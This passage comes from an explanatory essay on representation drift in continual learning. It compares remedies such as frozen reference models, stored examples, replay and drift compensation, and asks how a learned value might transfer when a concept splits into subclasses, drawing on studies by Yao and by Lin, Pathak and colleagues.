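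The notes can drift too. An agent that repeatedly summarises its memory may turn "prefers to meet friends in person" into "dislikes texting". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests tracking such changes by comparing the current memory with a reference record. That could catch a distorted note, but the comparison would also show a difference when the user had really changed their mind.

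### What the remedies preserve

Developers have several ways to limit drift or correct for it, and they preserve different things.

| Remedy | What it preserves | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference model | The old representations and all distances between them | The representations that the working model uses |
| Stored examples with a recomputed prototype | The cases that formed the concept | How the model represents those cases |
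| Replay during training | Much of the model's performance on old cases | The arrangement of cases inside the model |
| Drift compensation | An estimate of the old average, without the old cases | The accuracy of the estimate |

A frozen model is a copy that nobody trains further. If a researcher measures both the prototype and the subclasses in the copy, drift can't affect the result. But the old model may barely distinguish the subclasses. If it places their centres at distances of 0.400 and 0.404 from the prototype, the choice will never change, but it depends on a tiny difference. The copy can also act as a teacher for the working model, which is penalised for departing from it. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) describes both such teachers and methods that freeze the network's feature extractor. *EFC++* (2025) restricts movement only in the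 directions that mattered to earlier tasks, which leaves the model freer to learn.

Stored examples let a researcher recompute the prototype in the current network, so that it and the subclass centres are readings from the same moment. With exactly two subclasses, this has a surprising consequence. If the prototype is the average of all the old cases, and S₁ and S₂ supplied shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of them, the prototype lies on the line between the two centres, at distances

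*d*₁ = *s*₂D and *d*₂ = *s*₁D.

The larger subclass is therefore always closer, however the network changes the space. For example, distances of 0.40 and 0.52 would mean shares of about 57% and 43%. The choice is completely stable, but only because comparing distances to the prototype is equivalent to counting cases. With three or more subclasses, their arrangement in the space matters again, since one distant subclass can pull the average toward another.

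The system has to compute its prototype from the original examples. If it recomputes the prototype from recent cases, the prototype will shift with whatever the system has lately encountered or produced.

Replay mixes old examples into later training. Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large recent facts, then trained it on biographies and tested its memory of the facts. Without replay, accuracy was about 2%. Random replay at a ratio of 0.10 raised it to 61%, and replay of the concepts with the densest circuits raised it to 69%. At a ratio of 0.50, the two methods reached 82% and 86%. The benefit is large, but the tests measured recall, not distances between representations.

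When a system is learning a value, replay would also work against the exclusive version of the rule. If developers replay the old friendships with their old rewards, the system learns again that friendships in person, by text and with an AI companion are each worth 10. This preserves the value of the undivided concept, as a refactoring does. To make only one subclass inherit that value, the developers would have to change the rewards before replaying the cases.

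Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) tested some of these remedies on labels after a class splits. In *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, they trained networks to sort photographs of living things into 123 broad groups, then into 810 species. Freezing the old features worked poorly. Fine-tuning the old network on newly labelled photographs gave 73.6% accuracy, against about 65% for training from scratch. Adding the old photographs with their broad labels raised accuracy to 83.0%, and also using the known relation between groups and species raised it to 84.3%. A network trained with species labels for every photograph reached 84.5%.

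These experiments don't require choosing one subclass to inherit the old class's label. *CLEO* (2024) lets an old class stay in use after some of its members get more specific labels. *HCV* (2021) goes further and gives each new subclass its parent's label as well as its own, so a picture of a terrier still counts as a picture of a dog. A system that treated values this way would pass the old value to every subclass.

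No known study has tested any of these remedies on a value after a concept split. Such a test could start with Lin and colleagues' photographs. Researchers would reward an agent for finding any member of a broad group, teach it to distinguish the species, and then see which species it still looked for. If they also recorded the prototype and the species centres at each checkpoint, they could check whether the agent's choices changed when a different species centre became the nearest to the prototype.
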